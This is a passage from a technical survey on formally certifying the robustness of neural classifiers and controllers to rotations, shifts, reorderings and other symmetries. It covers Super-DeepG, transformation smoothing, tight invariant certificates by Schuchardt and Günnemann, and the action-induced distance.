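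DeepG, an earlier tool of this kind, builds the lower line by first sampling some angles and fitting the best line that lies below the sampled values. Next, it computes a Lipschitz bound on how fast the gap between curve and line can change. Finally, it lowers the line far enough to be valid between samples too. Suppose the samples are 0.1 degrees apart, the line is below the curve at each one, and the gap changes by at most 0.2 per degree. No angle is more than 0.05 degrees from a sample, so the line can be too high by at most 0.01, and lowering it by that amount makes it valid everywhere.

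DeepG solves a separate optimization problem for every pixel. Super-DeepG, by Cohen and colleagues, uses the fact that the best line must touch at least one sampled value, since otherwise the line could be raised. It tries each sample as the touching point and computes the slope with a simple formula, which a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels in parallel.

On MNIST, Super-DeepG certified 98 of 100 test digits for rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, which is every digit the network classified correctly. On CIFAR-10, where the network's ordinary accuracy was 74%, it certified 65% of the photographs for rotations of up to 10 degrees. DeepG certified the same shares but took 211 seconds per digit instead of 0.4, and 40 minutes per photograph instead of 8 seconds. The reported 526-fold speed-up for digits comes partly from the hardware, because DeepG ran on a conventional processor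 and Super-DeepG on a graphics processor. On Tiny ImageNet, which was too large for DeepG, Super-DeepG certified 18% of the pictures for up to 5 degrees.

Narrow intervals account for much of this success. Super-DeepG certified only 86% of the digits when it divided the 60-degree range into slices of 6 degrees, but 98% with slices of 1 degree. Batten and colleagues had instead tightened the enclosure, using bounds made of several straight pieces. Their method resolves up to 32% more verification cases than earlier methods and certifies 91% of the digits with 6-degree slices, at 28 seconds per image. Super-DeepG with 1-degree slices was faster and certified more of the digits.

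However, narrow slices can't always make up for a loose enclosure. Yang and colleagues' fast verifier, built for use in training, relies on fixed brightness ranges. It certifies about as many photographs as Super-DeepG on CIFAR-10 networks trained for it, but on the network with the 65% result it never certified more than 23%, even with slices of 0.000002 degrees.

*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* extends the piecewise bounds to a moving camera that views a flat scene, such as a road sign. The method certifies 76% of the MNIST images when the camera turns sideways by up to 1 degree, 25% at up to 5 degrees, and none at up to 10. Wide ranges loosen the enclosure, so some uncertified images may still be robust, and dividing the range would probably allow the method to certify some of them. The paper also tests a pilot-assistance network that detects whether the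 runway is visible, which its developers had not trained for robustness. The method certified 16% of the images when the camera moved by up to 10 centimetres, but only 1% when it turned by up to 1 degree.

The certified share also depends on what fills the empty edges of a moved picture. For sideways turns of up to 2.5 degrees on CIFAR-10, it was 34% with black edges and 42% when the edges repeated nearby pixels. Such a test therefore partly measures how the network reacts to the border.

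### Noise on the transformation

Randomized smoothing that adds noise to the transformation instead of the pixels works for brightness as well as for angles. Brightening a 224 by 224 colour image by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves it a Euclidean distance of about 39, far outside any practical certified ball. *TSS* reports that random brightness changes of up to 40% cut an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%.

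The smoothed classifier brightens or darkens the whole image by a random amount ε with standard deviation σ, and returns the most likely class. If an attacker has already brightened the image by a, the total change is a + ε. The problem now involves a single number, and the usual proof gives a stable prediction for

|a| < σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.2 and p = 0.9, this covers brightness changes of up to 0.26, whatever the size of the image. (The formula ignores pixels that reach pure black or white.)

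The argument works because two brightness changes in a row are equivalent to a single brightness change. *TSS* calls transformations with this property resolvable, and lists contrast changes, Gaussian blur and shifts by whole pixels as other examples. The best noise distribution depends on the transformation. For blur, whose strength can't be negative, exponential noise gives stronger certificates than Gaussian noise.

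Interpolation breaks this rule for rotation and scaling, so *TSS* returns to the finite cover for them. It rotates the image to many sampled angles and uses a Lipschitz bound on how much the image at any angle in between can differ from the nearest sample. The smoothing certificates must then be large enough to cover that difference. For rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, this gave a certified accuracy of 30.4% on ImageNet. The guarantee is weaker than those from linear bounds in that it holds only with high probability, but it applies to networks and images far larger than those tools can handle.

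### Features that do not change along the orbit

If a network receives only features that are the same for every transformed copy of an input, one can compare the features of two inputs without aligning the inputs first. This holds even for the combination of shifts, rotations and reorderings that makes registration hard.

*Certifying Robustness via Topological Representations* (Agerberg, Guidolin and colleagues, 2025) uses features that describe the holes in a point cloud. These features come from growing a ball around every point at the same speed. As the balls merge, they form loops around holes and later fill them. A persistence diagram records the ball radius at which each loop appears and the radius at which it disappears. For points spaced closely around a circle of radius 1, one loop appears as soon as neighbouring balls touch and disappears when the radius reaches 1. The diagram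 depends only on the distances between points, so moving the cloud rigidly or reordering its points leaves the diagram unchanged.

The distance between two diagrams is the largest mismatch left after pairing their loops as well as possible. Loops may stay unpaired, and a short-lived one then adds only a small mismatch. Agerberg and colleagues designed a network whose class scores each change by at most K times this distance. The gap between two scores therefore changes by at most 2K times the distance, so the certified radius is margin / (2K). With a margin of 0.4 and K = 1, the radius is 0.2.

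They tested the network on ORBIT5K, a collection of point clouds in five classes, and compared it with an ordinary network that reads the same diagrams.

| Change to the diagram | New network, certified accuracy | Ordinary network, accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% | 84.4% |
| Up to 0.00001 | 79.6% | 27.4% |
| Up to 0.1 | 74.6% | 24.8% |
| Up to 1 | 51.3% | 24.8% |

The ordinary network is just as invariant as the new one, yet a tiny change to the diagram reduces its accuracy to nearly 20%, the level of guessing. However, the attack edited the diagram directly, whereas a real attacker has to move points and may not be able to produce every diagram. The certified radii are also distances between diagrams. Stability theorems limit how far a diagram can change when the points move, so these radii imply a guarantee for the point clouds too, but Agerberg and colleagues don't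 report its size.

### One safety proof for many states

Control engineers use symmetry similarly, to avoid repeating a safety proof for every position of a vehicle. Their proofs often rely on reachable sets. A ship's reachable set contains every position and heading it could have within, say, ten seconds, given its starting state, controls and any disturbance from wind or waves. Computing one takes a lot of processing time, and a planner may need one for every cell of a fine grid of starting states.

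Sibai, Huriot and colleagues (2024), in *Symmetry-based Abstraction Algorithm for Accelerating Symbolic Control Synthesis*, build on a theorem about systems with symmetric dynamics. If the starting states, controls and disturbances are transformed by a symmetry, the reachable set is transformed in the same way. A conservative estimate of the set remains conservative after the transformation. For a ship whose state consists of two coordinates and a heading, shifts and rotations can turn any state into any other. On a grid of 100 by 100 positions and 36 headings, the planner can therefore compute one reachable set per control setting instead of 360,000, and transform it as needed.

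The transformation also applies to the disturbances, which is easy to overlook. If the wind can blow equally hard from any direction, rotating the set of possible winds leaves that set unchanged. But if the wind always blows from the west, a result for a ship heading north doesn't apply to the same ship heading east, unless the wind turns with it.

The obstacles don't have to be symmetric in this method, because the planner checks each transformed reachable set against the actual map. Transferring a finished safety verdict demands more. Wiltz and Dimarogonas (2025), in *Leveraging Equivariances and Symmetries in the Control Barrier Function Synthesis*, study functions that assign a safety value to each state, such that a controller can keep the system safe from any state with a non-negative value. They prove that two symmetric states have the same value under three conditions:

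1. The safety constraint is the same at both states, as it is for two points equally far from a round obstacle.
2. The dynamics are symmetric, and the transformation maps the available controls exactly onto themselves. A car that turns left more sharply than right fails this condition for mirror images.
3. The set of states already known to be safe has the same symmetry.

For a car near a round obstacle, the value depends only on the distance to the obstacle and the heading relative to it, so it can be computed from two numbers instead of three. The orbit argument for classifiers needs no condition on the surroundings because its conclusion concerns only the network's output, whereas a safety claim also depends on where the obstacles are. Around an irregular obstacle, the condition on the surroundings fails even if the car's dynamics are symmetric. Wiltz and Dimarogonas show how to still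 use the symmetry of the dynamics to build a safety function for the new obstacle from transformed pieces of a known safety function.

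## Building invariance into the certificate itself

The orbit argument uses invariance only after the ball has been certified. Randomized smoothing sets the ball's radius by assuming the worst base classifier consistent with the probability p, and that classifier has a flat decision boundary. No rotation-invariant classifier has such a boundary, so the radius allows for a classifier that premise 2 already rules out.

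Schuchardt and Günnemann therefore restricted the proof to invariant classifiers from the start and asked how much the certified region grows. The resulting certificate is tight, meaning it is the strongest one that follows from p and the symmetry, the only things known about the model. They call this approach gray-box because it combines black-box queries to the model with one fact about its structure.

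### The worst classifier as a budget problem

Let X be the clean input, X′ the attacked input and y the predicted label. Among all base classifiers that return y with probability at least p when the noise is centred on X, the worst is the one that returns y least often when the noise is centred on X′. If even this classifier returns y more than half the time around X′, the smoothed prediction at X′ must still be y.

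The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result about statistical tests, shows how to find it. For each possible noisy input, we compute the ratio of its likelihood around X′ to its likelihood around X. We then assign the label y to the inputs with the lowest ratios first, stopping when their total probability around X reaches p.

Suppose, for example, that there are only four possible noisy inputs, and p = 0.7.

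| Noisy input | Probability around X | Probability around X′ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 |

The worst classifier returns y for A and B. The probability of y is then exactly 0.7 around X but only 0.3 around X′, so there is no certificate.

Now suppose a rotation turns A into D, and the classifier is known to be invariant to rotation, so A and D must share a label. Together they have probability 0.5 around each centre, so their joint ratio is 1. Any set that reaches 0.7 around X must now contain both A and D. The worst such set is A, B and D, which has probability 0.7 around X′, so the prediction is certified with the same p and the same noise.

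For Gaussian noise, the logarithm of the ratio is linear in the noisy input Z, so the inputs with a given ratio form a flat surface perpendicular to the perturbation Δ = X′ − X. This is why the worst unrestricted classifier has a flat boundary.

### Removing the constraint with a canonical map

Invariance imposes infinitely many conditions on the classifier, one for each input and each rotation, and the Neyman–Pearson lemma doesn't handle such conditions directly. Schuchardt and Günnemann remove these conditions with a canonical map c, which sends all members of an orbit to one representative. Any classifier whose output depends only on c(Z) is invariant. Conversely, every invariant classifier gives Z and c(Z) the same label, so its output depends only on c(Z). Searching over invariant classifiers of Z is therefore the same as searching over all classifiers of c(Z).

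The proof uses the map, but the network doesn't have to. Such maps can be discontinuous, but this doesn't affect the proof, which depends only on the probabilities of the representatives.

It remains to compare how likely each representative is around X and around X′. In the four-input example, the probability of the representative of A and D was the sum of their two probabilities. With a continuous group, the sum becomes an average over the group. Theorem 3 in Schuchardt and Günnemann states that the worst invariant classifier returns y at Z exactly when

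β(Z, X′) / β(Z, X) ≤ κ,

where

β(Z, X) = average of exp(−‖t∘Z − X‖² / 2σ²) over all t in the group.

The exponential is a Gaussian kernel, a number that is close to 1 when t∘Z is near X and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. Averaging it over the group measures how close Z comes to X when the group is free to move it. The worst classifier abandons the label y for inputs whose transformed copies are much closer to X′ than to X. The threshold κ is set so that the classifier returns y with probability p around X. (For shifts, which range over an unbounded set, an integral replaces the average.)

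### Straight orbits and curved ones

For shifts, the tight certificate is identical to the orbit-based one (Theorem 4). The orbit-based method removes the shared shift from Δ before applying the ordinary certificate. The worst unrestricted classifier then depends only on the inner product of Z with Δ, the sum of the products of their matching entries. Adding the same vector to every point of Z doesn't change this inner product, because each column of Δ now sums to zero. The worst classifier is therefore already shift-invariant, so restricting the search to shift-invariant classifiers doesn't exclude it.

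In the example of two points on a line, with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certificate covered every pair whose gap lay between 0.09 and 1.91. The classifier that returns y whenever the gap is below 1.91 is shift-invariant. Under the noise, it returns y with probability 0.9 at the clean gap of 1 and 0.5 at a gap of 1.91. A shift-invariant model consistent with everything known can therefore change its label at 1.91, so no proof from the same information could widen this range.

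For rotations, however, the orbit-based certificate is not tight (Theorem 5). Once the attacked cloud is rotated into its best alignment with X, the ordinary worst-case classifier assigns the label y to a half-space, the set of inputs on one side of a flat boundary. Some rotation always maps a half-space to a different one, so this classifier is never rotation-invariant. Every invariant classifier with the same p therefore keeps the label y at X′ with a higher probability than this worst case, so the true certified region must be larger than the union of orbits.

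The shape of the orbits explains both theorems. Alignment removes the part of Δ that points along the orbit, so the flat boundary is parallel to the orbit at X. An orbit under shifts is straight and stays parallel to the boundary, while an orbit under rotation curves away and crosses it. The effect of this curvature depends on how much the orbit bends within the cloud of noisy copies, and therefore on the size of the noise relative to the orbit.

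### The formula for rotations in the plane

In two dimensions, the average over all angles has a known form. For a noisy cloud Z, let a be the inner product of Z with X, and let b be the inner product of Z with X after X has made a quarter turn. As Z rotates by an angle θ, its inner product with X traces a wave, a·cos θ + b·sin θ up to the sign convention for b. The wave's height is

s = √(a² + b²).

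So s is the largest inner product with X that any rotation of Z can reach, and it measures how well the two clouds can be aligned. Averaging the exponential of such a wave over a full turn gives I₀(s/σ²), where I₀ is the modified Bessel function of order zero, a standard function that starts at 1 and eventually grows almost exponentially. With s′ for the same quantity computed from X′, the worst rotation-invariant classifier of Theorem 6 returns y when

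I₀(s′/σ²) / I₀(s/σ²)

is below a threshold. In words, it keeps the label unless the noisy cloud aligns much better with the attacked input than with the clean one.

A chair seen from above as 1,024 points has 2,048 coordinates, but this test depends on only four numbers, the pair a and b for X and the corresponding pair for X′. Each is a fixed weighted sum of Gaussian entries, so together they follow a four-dimensional normal distribution, whatever the number of points. A program samples these numbers for noisy inputs around X to set the threshold, then for noisy inputs around X′ to estimate how often the worst classifier still returns y. This sampling doesn't query the network, whose predictions enter only through p. It introduces statistical error, so the program has to use confidence bounds here as well.

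The three-dimensional version takes more work, because Schuchardt and Günnemann have to compute the average over rotations by numerical integration and sample several times as many numbers. Invariance to shifts is easier to add, since one can centre the clouds and then apply the result for rotations.

In the plane, the tight certificate also depends on the lengths of X and Δ and on the components of Δ in the directions that scale and rotate X. One perturbation can therefore be certified while another of the same length is not, even when neither contains a rotation that alignment could remove. Stating a single radius requires first finding the least favourable direction.

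### A point close to the centre

The simplest cloud that can rotate is a single point in the plane. A rotation-invariant classifier can use only the point's distance from the origin. Let σ = 0.5 and p = 0.8, and let the clean point lie 0.01 from the origin. The attacker moves the point directly away from the origin, which for a single point is the same as enlarging the cloud.

Without invariance, the worst classifier has a straight boundary 0.42 from the clean point, and the certificate ends there. Alignment doesn't help, because an outward move contains no rotation. The worst invariant classifier returns y inside a circle around the origin. The circle needs a radius of 0.90 for noisy copies of the clean point to land inside it with probability 0.8. When the point has moved out to a distance of 0.73, its noisy copies land inside only half the time. This agrees with Schuchardt and Günnemann,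 who report that the largest certifiable scaling perturbation rises from 0.4 to 0.73 for a data norm ‖X‖ of 0.01.

The gain is large because the attacker can move the point in only one direction, while the classifier's boundary has to surround the origin. A region with a circular boundary loses probability more slowly than one with a straight boundary as the point moves towards the boundary.

We can also make the comparison in reverse by asking how consistent the base classifier must be for a given perturbation to be certifiable. For data very close to the origin, the smallest sufficient values of p are as follows.

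| Length of the perturbation | Smallest p, ordinary or orbit-based | Smallest p, tight |
|---|---|---|
| σ/4 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| σ | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 2σ | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 3σ | 0.999 | 0.993 |

For a perturbation of length σ, building invariance into the certificate lets the base classifier be wrong on a third of the noisy copies instead of a sixth. The advantage is small at both ends of the table. Under either certificate, the classifier must be right on little more than half the copies for a short perturbation and on nearly all of them for one of length 3σ.

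The advantage shrinks quickly as the clean point moves away from the origin. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.8, the ordinary radius is 0.42 everywhere. The tight certificate covers an outward move of about 0.47 from a point at distance 0.5 from the origin, and about 0.42 from a point at distance 5. At the larger distance, the circle is so large that the part of it near the noisy copies is almost straight. Once ‖X‖ is several times σ, the relative gain for an outward move is roughly σ² / (4‖X‖²).

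This also holds for clouds with many points, where ‖X‖ is the norm of the whole cloud. Schuchardt and Günnemann scanned perturbations in many directions. When the norm was a hundredth of σ, the tight certificate improved on the ordinary one for perturbations in every direction. When the norm was ten times σ, it improved only for those that closely resembled a rotation of the clean input, and the orbit-based certificate already handles these by alignment.

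### Results on point clouds

The tests on MNIST and ModelNet40 fall in the range where the theory predicts almost no gain. In the rotation test, where ordinary smoothing failed at 2 degrees, the tight certificate barely changed as the angle grew and matched the orbit-based one.

Schuchardt and Günnemann repeated the comparison for angles up to 90 degrees, with σ between 0.05 and 0.2 and random perturbations of length 0.5σ, σ and 2σ. On ModelNet40, they rotated the objects about random axes and tested three rotation-invariant classifiers, two based on PointNet and one on DGCNN, a network that connects each point to its nearest neighbours. The tight certificate gave no noticeable benefit in any of these cases.

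On MNIST, the tight certificate's guaranteed lower bound never beat the orbit-based certificate's, and it was visibly worse for scaling attacks with σ = 0.1. In theory a tight certificate can't be weaker, but this one estimates the worst classifier's behaviour from 10,000 samples and subtracts a safety margin for the error. The orbit-based certificate computes that behaviour exactly. When the theoretical gain is close to zero, the safety margin is larger than the gain.

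The ratio of norm to noise explains why. The average MNIST cloud has a norm of 10.67, and the smoothed classifiers fell below 50% accuracy when σ exceeded 0.25, so every useful setting had a ratio above 40. For a scaling attack with σ = 0.2, the estimate above gives a gain of about 0.01% of the radius. Testing random perturbations did not hide a larger gain, because the scan over directions had found nothing better at large norms.

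Shrinking the data doesn't help, because the certificate depends only on lengths relative to σ. A cloud half the size with the same noise is equivalent to the original cloud with twice the noise, and is just as hard to classify. The ratio of the horizontal coordinates' norm to σ also grows with the number of points. For the chair, with 1,024 points typically half a metre from the vertical axis, this norm is 16 metres, so σ would have to be about 16 metres to equal it. Four points at the same distance have a norm of 1 metre, only twice a σ of 0.5 metres. Tight rotation certificates could therefore matter for inputs with only a few points, if a classifier can tolerate that much noise.

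For ordinary point clouds, taking the union of orbits certifies nearly the largest set of inputs that smoothing and rotation invariance together allow. A user would gain more from raising p.

### Reflections and reorderings

Schuchardt and Günnemann derived tight certificates for shifts, rotations and the two combined, but not for reflections or reorderings. The orbit-based certificate covers the last two, but no tight certificate for either appears to have been published since.

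The argument behind Theorem 5 suggests that considering only classifiers that are invariant to reordering should enlarge the certified region, unless the perturbation Δ is a pure shift. The worst unrestricted classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to Δ. This boundary is unchanged by every reordering only if all rows of Δ are equal, which makes Δ a pure shift. For any other Δ, the invariance requirement excludes this classifier.

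The certificate is hard to compute when the invariance is to the order of N points. Averaging the Gaussian kernel over all orders gives, apart from factors that don't affect the test, the permanent of an N × N matrix whose entries compare each noisy point with each clean one. A permanent is defined like a determinant but without the minus signs. No efficient exact method for computing permanents is known in general, and a certificate would need to compute a permanent for every noise sample. A single mirror reflection is much easier because the average has only two terms.

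A tight certificate for reordering might also help more in practice than the one for rotation. The benefit of averaging depends on whether noise can move an input close to its own transformed copies. A half turn moves the chair's matrix by 32, much farther than the noise does. Swapping two neighbouring points that are 3 centimetres apart moves it by only 0.04, less than a typical σ. Noise of 10 centimetres per coordinate mixes up neighbouring points, so the noise distributions around very many reordered copies overlap. How much this would add to the certified region is unknown.

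### Certificates without sampling

A certificate that analyzes the network's internals would avoid the statistical error of smoothing. For reorderings there is one such method, 3DVerifier, which works on PointNet. It proves robustness to perturbations with an average length of 0.959. Schuchardt and colleagues point out that, because PointNet ignores the order of points, the same figure applies when an attacker also reorders the cloud, if distance is measured after the best matching of points. However, 3DVerifier can't handle DGCNN, which was both more accurate and more provably robust than PointNet in Schuchardt and colleagues' smoothing experiments with larger σ.

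No comparable verifier appears to exist for ordinary rotation-invariant point-cloud networks. The topological network of Agerberg and colleagues comes closest, but its certified radii are distances between persistence diagrams. The radii that Wang and colleagues give for image networks are only estimates.

A Lipschitz certificate with a valid constant L would supply what is missing, and for such certificates the union of orbits is always the best possible answer, even for rotations. To see this, let u(Z) be the action-induced distance from Z to the clean input X. It is the same for every rotated copy of Z, and it never changes faster than Z moves. Now build a classifier with two scores,

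m/2 − L·u(Z)/√2 and −m/2 + L·u(Z)/√2.

This model is invariant, has Lipschitz constant L and has margin m at X. Its two scores are equal where u(Z) = m / (√2 · L), which is the usual certified radius. A model that shares every known property of the real one can therefore change its label at the edge of the enlarged region. A smoothing certificate can still be improved because p is an average over many noisy inputs, and invariance restricts which averages are possible. A Lipschitz bound limits the change between each pair of inputs separately, and alignment already provides the full benefit of invariance for such a bound.

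Building a rotation-invariant network with a known L requires invariant features that don't amplify distances. *Group-invariant max filtering* (2022) studies such features. A max filter returns the largest inner product between a fixed template and any transformed copy of the input. The quantity s in the Bessel formula is an example, with X as the template. For rotations in space, the singular value decomposition used for alignment gives the maximum directly.

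If the template has length 1, the feature changes by at most the action-induced distance between two inputs. Let d be the distance between Z and Z′ after the best alignment. Rotating the aligned inputs together preserves this distance, so their inner products with the template differ by at most d at every rotation, and the two maxima therefore also differ by at most d. For several templates, the Lipschitz constant of the list of features is at most the square root of the sum of the templates' squared lengths. For example, it is at most 1 for 64 templates of length 1/8. Feeding these features into a network with Lipschitz constant 1 and a margin of 1 would certify every input within an action-induced distance of 0.71, without noise or sampling.

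Such a bound guarantees that the certificate is correct, but not that it is useful, since features that ignored the input altogether would also satisfy it. Useful features also need a lower bound, so that inputs from clearly different orbits get clearly different features. For a finite group with m members, *Group-invariant max filtering* proves that n randomly chosen templates provide this lower bound with probability at least 1 − e^(−n/(12m²)). For the four quarter turns of a picture, 1,000 templates are enough to guarantee a probability above 99%. For a group with 100 members, the same guarantee requires more than half a million templates under this formula.

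That paper left open whether every set of max filters that separates all orbits also has a positive lower bound. A theorem in *Distortion of Random Max Filters over Reflection Groups* (2026) implies that it does for finite groups that preserve distances. The theorem covers all continuous, piecewise linear invariant maps whose output scales in proportion to the input, including max filters, sorting and invariant ReLU networks without bias terms (the constants a layer normally adds). As few as 2d templates can therefore give a positive lower bound for inputs with d coordinates, or 6,144 templates for a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels. But the bound can still be very small, in which case two different objects would have nearly the same features.

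Brau and colleagues warn that a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can produce correct certificates with radii close to zero if it was not trained for large margins. A deterministic certificate for rotation-invariant classifiers looks feasible with existing components, but nobody seems to have reported certified accuracy for such a design on point clouds, so the evidence so far supports smoothing with orbits.

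## Which inputs a proof ought to cover

The orbit argument starts from the model's symmetry and proves which inputs get the same prediction, but not whether they should. A rotation-invariant classifier gives a handwritten 6 the same label after a half turn, even though the image now shows a 9. The same invariance is desirable for outlining cell nuclei in microscope images. Schuchardt and colleagues point out that the 2022 work on orbit-based certificates did not discuss whether inputs should share a prediction, so they start from the task rather than the model.

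The task defines an unknown function y that gives the correct output for every input. We may know the symmetry of y without being able to write y down. For example, no simple formula gives the forces on a molecule's atoms, but we know that rotating the molecule rotates the forces with it. In symbols, y(t∘x) = t∘y(x) for every transformation t in the symmetry group. The model f that approximates y might not have this symmetry.

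### Three requirements for a distance

Ordinary robustness concerns all inputs x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε, where d is a distance such as the Euclidean one. This set may contain a slightly perturbed chair but not the same perturbed chair rotated by a quarter turn, so a model could pass the test and still mislabel the rotated chair. Raising ε does not help, because the larger set can also include objects that are not chairs. For the chair from the earlier examples, the ball needs a radius of 32 to include a half turn. Sliding every point horizontally onto the vertical axis, which collapses the chair into a pole, moves the matrix by only 16, so a model robust on that ball would have to classify the pole as a chair.

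Schuchardt and colleagues therefore look for a new distance d̂ that meets three requirements:

1. It ignores the symmetry: d̂(x, t∘x′) = d̂(x, x′) for every t in the group.
2. It never exceeds the original distance: d̂(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x′). Small measurement errors then still count as small.
3. It is the largest function that meets the other two requirements. Otherwise, a function that is zero for every pair would qualify.

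Exactly one function meets all three, the action-induced distance:

d̂(x, x′) = min d(x, t∘x′) over all t in the group.

The proof combines the first two requirements, which give d̂(x, x′) = d̂(x, t∘x′) ≤ d(x, t∘x′) for every t, so d̂(x, x′) can't exceed the minimum of d(x, t∘x′) over t. This minimum itself meets both requirements. Transforming x′ only reorders the values being minimized, so the minimum doesn't change, and it can't exceed d(x, x′), which is one of those values because the group contains the identity. The minimum is therefore the largest function allowed.

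This determines d̂ only after the user has chosen d. One option is the Hausdorff distance, the largest distance from a point in either cloud to the nearest point in the other. It ignores the order of the points, so taking the minimum over reorderings doesn't change it. If every point of the chair moves by 10 centimetres, the Euclidean distance is 3.2 but the Hausdorff distance is at most 0.1. Both are legitimate choices of d, and the user has to decide which kind of change counts as small.

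Schuchardt and colleagues don't claim to have invented this kind of distance, which for point clouds under shifts, rotations and reorderings is the registration distance. For graphs under renumbering of the nodes, it is the graph edit distance that weights inserting and deleting an edge equally. Suppose an attacker takes a chain of three nodes, with edges 1–2 and 2–3, and replaces the edge 1–2 with 1–3. This deletes one edge and inserts another, but the graph is still a chain of three nodes, so the edit distance is zero. Mathematicians study the same minimum under the name quotient metric, for instance in *Approximation theorems in bilipschitz invariant theory* (2026).

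Measured with the action-induced distance, the enlarged certified region for a ball of radius ε is itself a ball of radius ε.

### Comparing outputs

Suppose the force on an atom is (1, 0), and we rotate the molecule a quarter turn anticlockwise. The correct force is now (0, 1), which is 1.41 away from the original. Even a perfect model would therefore fail a robustness test that required its output to stay almost the same.

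The comparison must undo the particular transformation t that produced the input. Undoing the quarter turn takes the correct force, (0, 1), back to (1, 0), but takes a wrong output of (0, −1) to (−1, 0), which reveals the error. If any rotation could be used to align the outputs, as with the inputs, the wrong output would pass, since some rotation turns (0, −1) into (1, 0).

Let d_out be a distance between outputs. Schuchardt and colleagues call the prediction f(x) robust, with input budget ε and output tolerance δ, if

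d_out(f(x), t⁻¹∘f(t∘x′)) ≤ δ for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε and every t in the group.

An attacker may change the input slightly and then apply any transformation in the group. After we undo that transformation on the output, the prediction must be within δ of the original one. For an ordinary classifier, transformations don't change the labels, so δ = 0 requires all these inputs to get the same label as the original.

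If only part of the output matters, such as the label of node 5, a program must restore a renumbered graph's old numbering before looking up that part. Node 5 in the renumbered graph may be a different node.

If the group contains only the identity, the definition reduces to ordinary robustness. If ε = 0, the attacker can only transform the input, and δ bounds the model's equivariance error, which researchers often measure anyway. Certificates for a limited range of rotation angles correspond to ε = 0 with t restricted to that range.

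The definition uses the task's symmetry group, so the user must know that group in advance. The definition also leaves out some symmetries, such as the local gauge symmetries of physics.

### What older certificates already prove

Checking this definition directly would mean searching over every transformation as well as every small perturbation. Proposition 2 of Schuchardt and colleagues removes the search over transformations. If f is equivariant under the task's group, its prediction is robust in the new sense if and only if it is robust in the ordinary sense, with the same ε and δ.

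The proof takes one line. Since f is equivariant,

t⁻¹∘f(t∘x′) = t⁻¹∘t∘f(x′) = f(x′).

The output error is therefore d_out(f(x), f(x′)) for every t, which is the error that ordinary robustness limits.

Whatever the model's symmetries, a prediction that is robust in the new sense is also robust in the ordinary sense, because the group contains the identity. An ordinary adversarial example therefore disproves both kinds of robustness.

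Many existing certificates prove more than their developers stated. *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) certifies networks in which each node repeatedly combines its own features with those of its neighbours. Such a network treats all nodes alike, so renumbering them only reorders its outputs. A certificate for one numbering of the graph therefore holds for every numbering.

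The certified model must have the symmetry, and that model may differ from the base network. *AGNNCert* (2025) divides a graph into subgraphs, classifies each one and takes a vote. The vote provably stays the same if no more than a computed number of edges are added or deleted. But if the rule for dividing the graph depends on the node numbers, renumbering the nodes could change the subgraphs and the vote. The guarantee would then not extend to edit distance, even if the base network were equivariant.

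A similar condition applies when the attacker changes the training data. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) measures such an attack as the number of changed labels plus the number of inserted and deleted edges. Its guarantee would extend to renumbered training graphs only if the whole training procedure were equivariant, including any step that partitions the data.

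Siegel, Hordan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Approximation Rates for Group Equivariant Learning*, prove a parallel result for Lipschitz constants. If a function f is invariant under a group that preserves distances, its Lipschitz constant L is the same for the ordinary and the action-induced distance. This is because f(x′) = f(t∘x′), where t is the group element that best aligns x′ with x, so f(x′) differs from f(x) by at most L times the action-induced distance.

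Siegel and colleagues' main theorems address the concern that building symmetry into equivariant models might limit what they can represent. For several architectures, they prove that the number of parameters needed to approximate an invariant function grows at the same rate as for an ordinary ReLU network. The rates ignore constant factors, and the theorems don't cover some popular rotation-equivariant designs. Schuchardt and colleagues concede that models without built-in symmetry, such as vision transformers, perform better on some tasks. Siegel and colleagues' results suggest that such differences come from training and the amount of data needed, not from what the networks can represent.

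### Transformations that change distances

The action-induced distance assumes that the group preserves distances, so that d(t∘x, t∘x′) = d(x, x′). This rules out scaling.

With scaling, the smallest distance we can reach depends on which input is clean. Take the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1), and suppose we may multiply the perturbed one by any positive number. If (1, 0) is clean, halving (1, 1) gives the smallest distance, about 0.71. If (1, 1) is clean, no rescaling of (1, 0) brings it closer than 1.

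Allowing both inputs to change would remove this asymmetry but make the distance useless for scaling, because shrinking any two inputs towards zero brings them together. Schuchardt and colleagues reject this version because it can be smaller than the one-sided minimum and so preserves less of the original distance.

Schuchardt and colleagues also describe an alternative that keeps the original budget d(x, x′) ≤ ε but transforms the clean and perturbed inputs separately, then undoes each transformation before comparing the outputs. Proposition 2 still holds because its proof uses only equivariance. However, the guarantee then covers the model's predictions at every transformed copy of x instead of the single prediction f(x). They consider this a poorer generalization of ordinary robustness and advise anyone who uses it to say so explicitly.

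With scaling, the minimum distance may not exist. If the clean input is (1, 0) and the perturbed input is (−1, 0), shrinking the perturbed input brings the distance closer to 1, but no positive scaling factor makes it exactly 1. The definition then has to use the limiting value and include such borderline inputs separately.

### Point clouds and molecules

Schuchardt and colleagues tested the approach with types of randomized smoothing that preserve the relevant symmetry. On ModelNet40, they smoothed PointNet and DGCNN, whose outputs don't depend on the order of the points. The distance between two point clouds is the Euclidean distance after the best matching of their points. The versions of the models they used were not rotation-invariant, so the certificates cover a chair whose points have been reordered but not one that has been rotated.

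With σ = 0.05, PointNet classified 88.0% of the objects correctly and DGCNN 90.4%, and their certified accuracies were almost the same at most distances. With σ = 0.25, their accuracies fell to 75.5% and 79.9%, and DGCNN's certified accuracy was up to 6.3 percentage points higher than PointNet's. The largest certified distance was about 0.8. An ordinary smoothing certificate for the same models would give exactly these numbers, but here swapping two distant points of a chair adds nothing to the distance.

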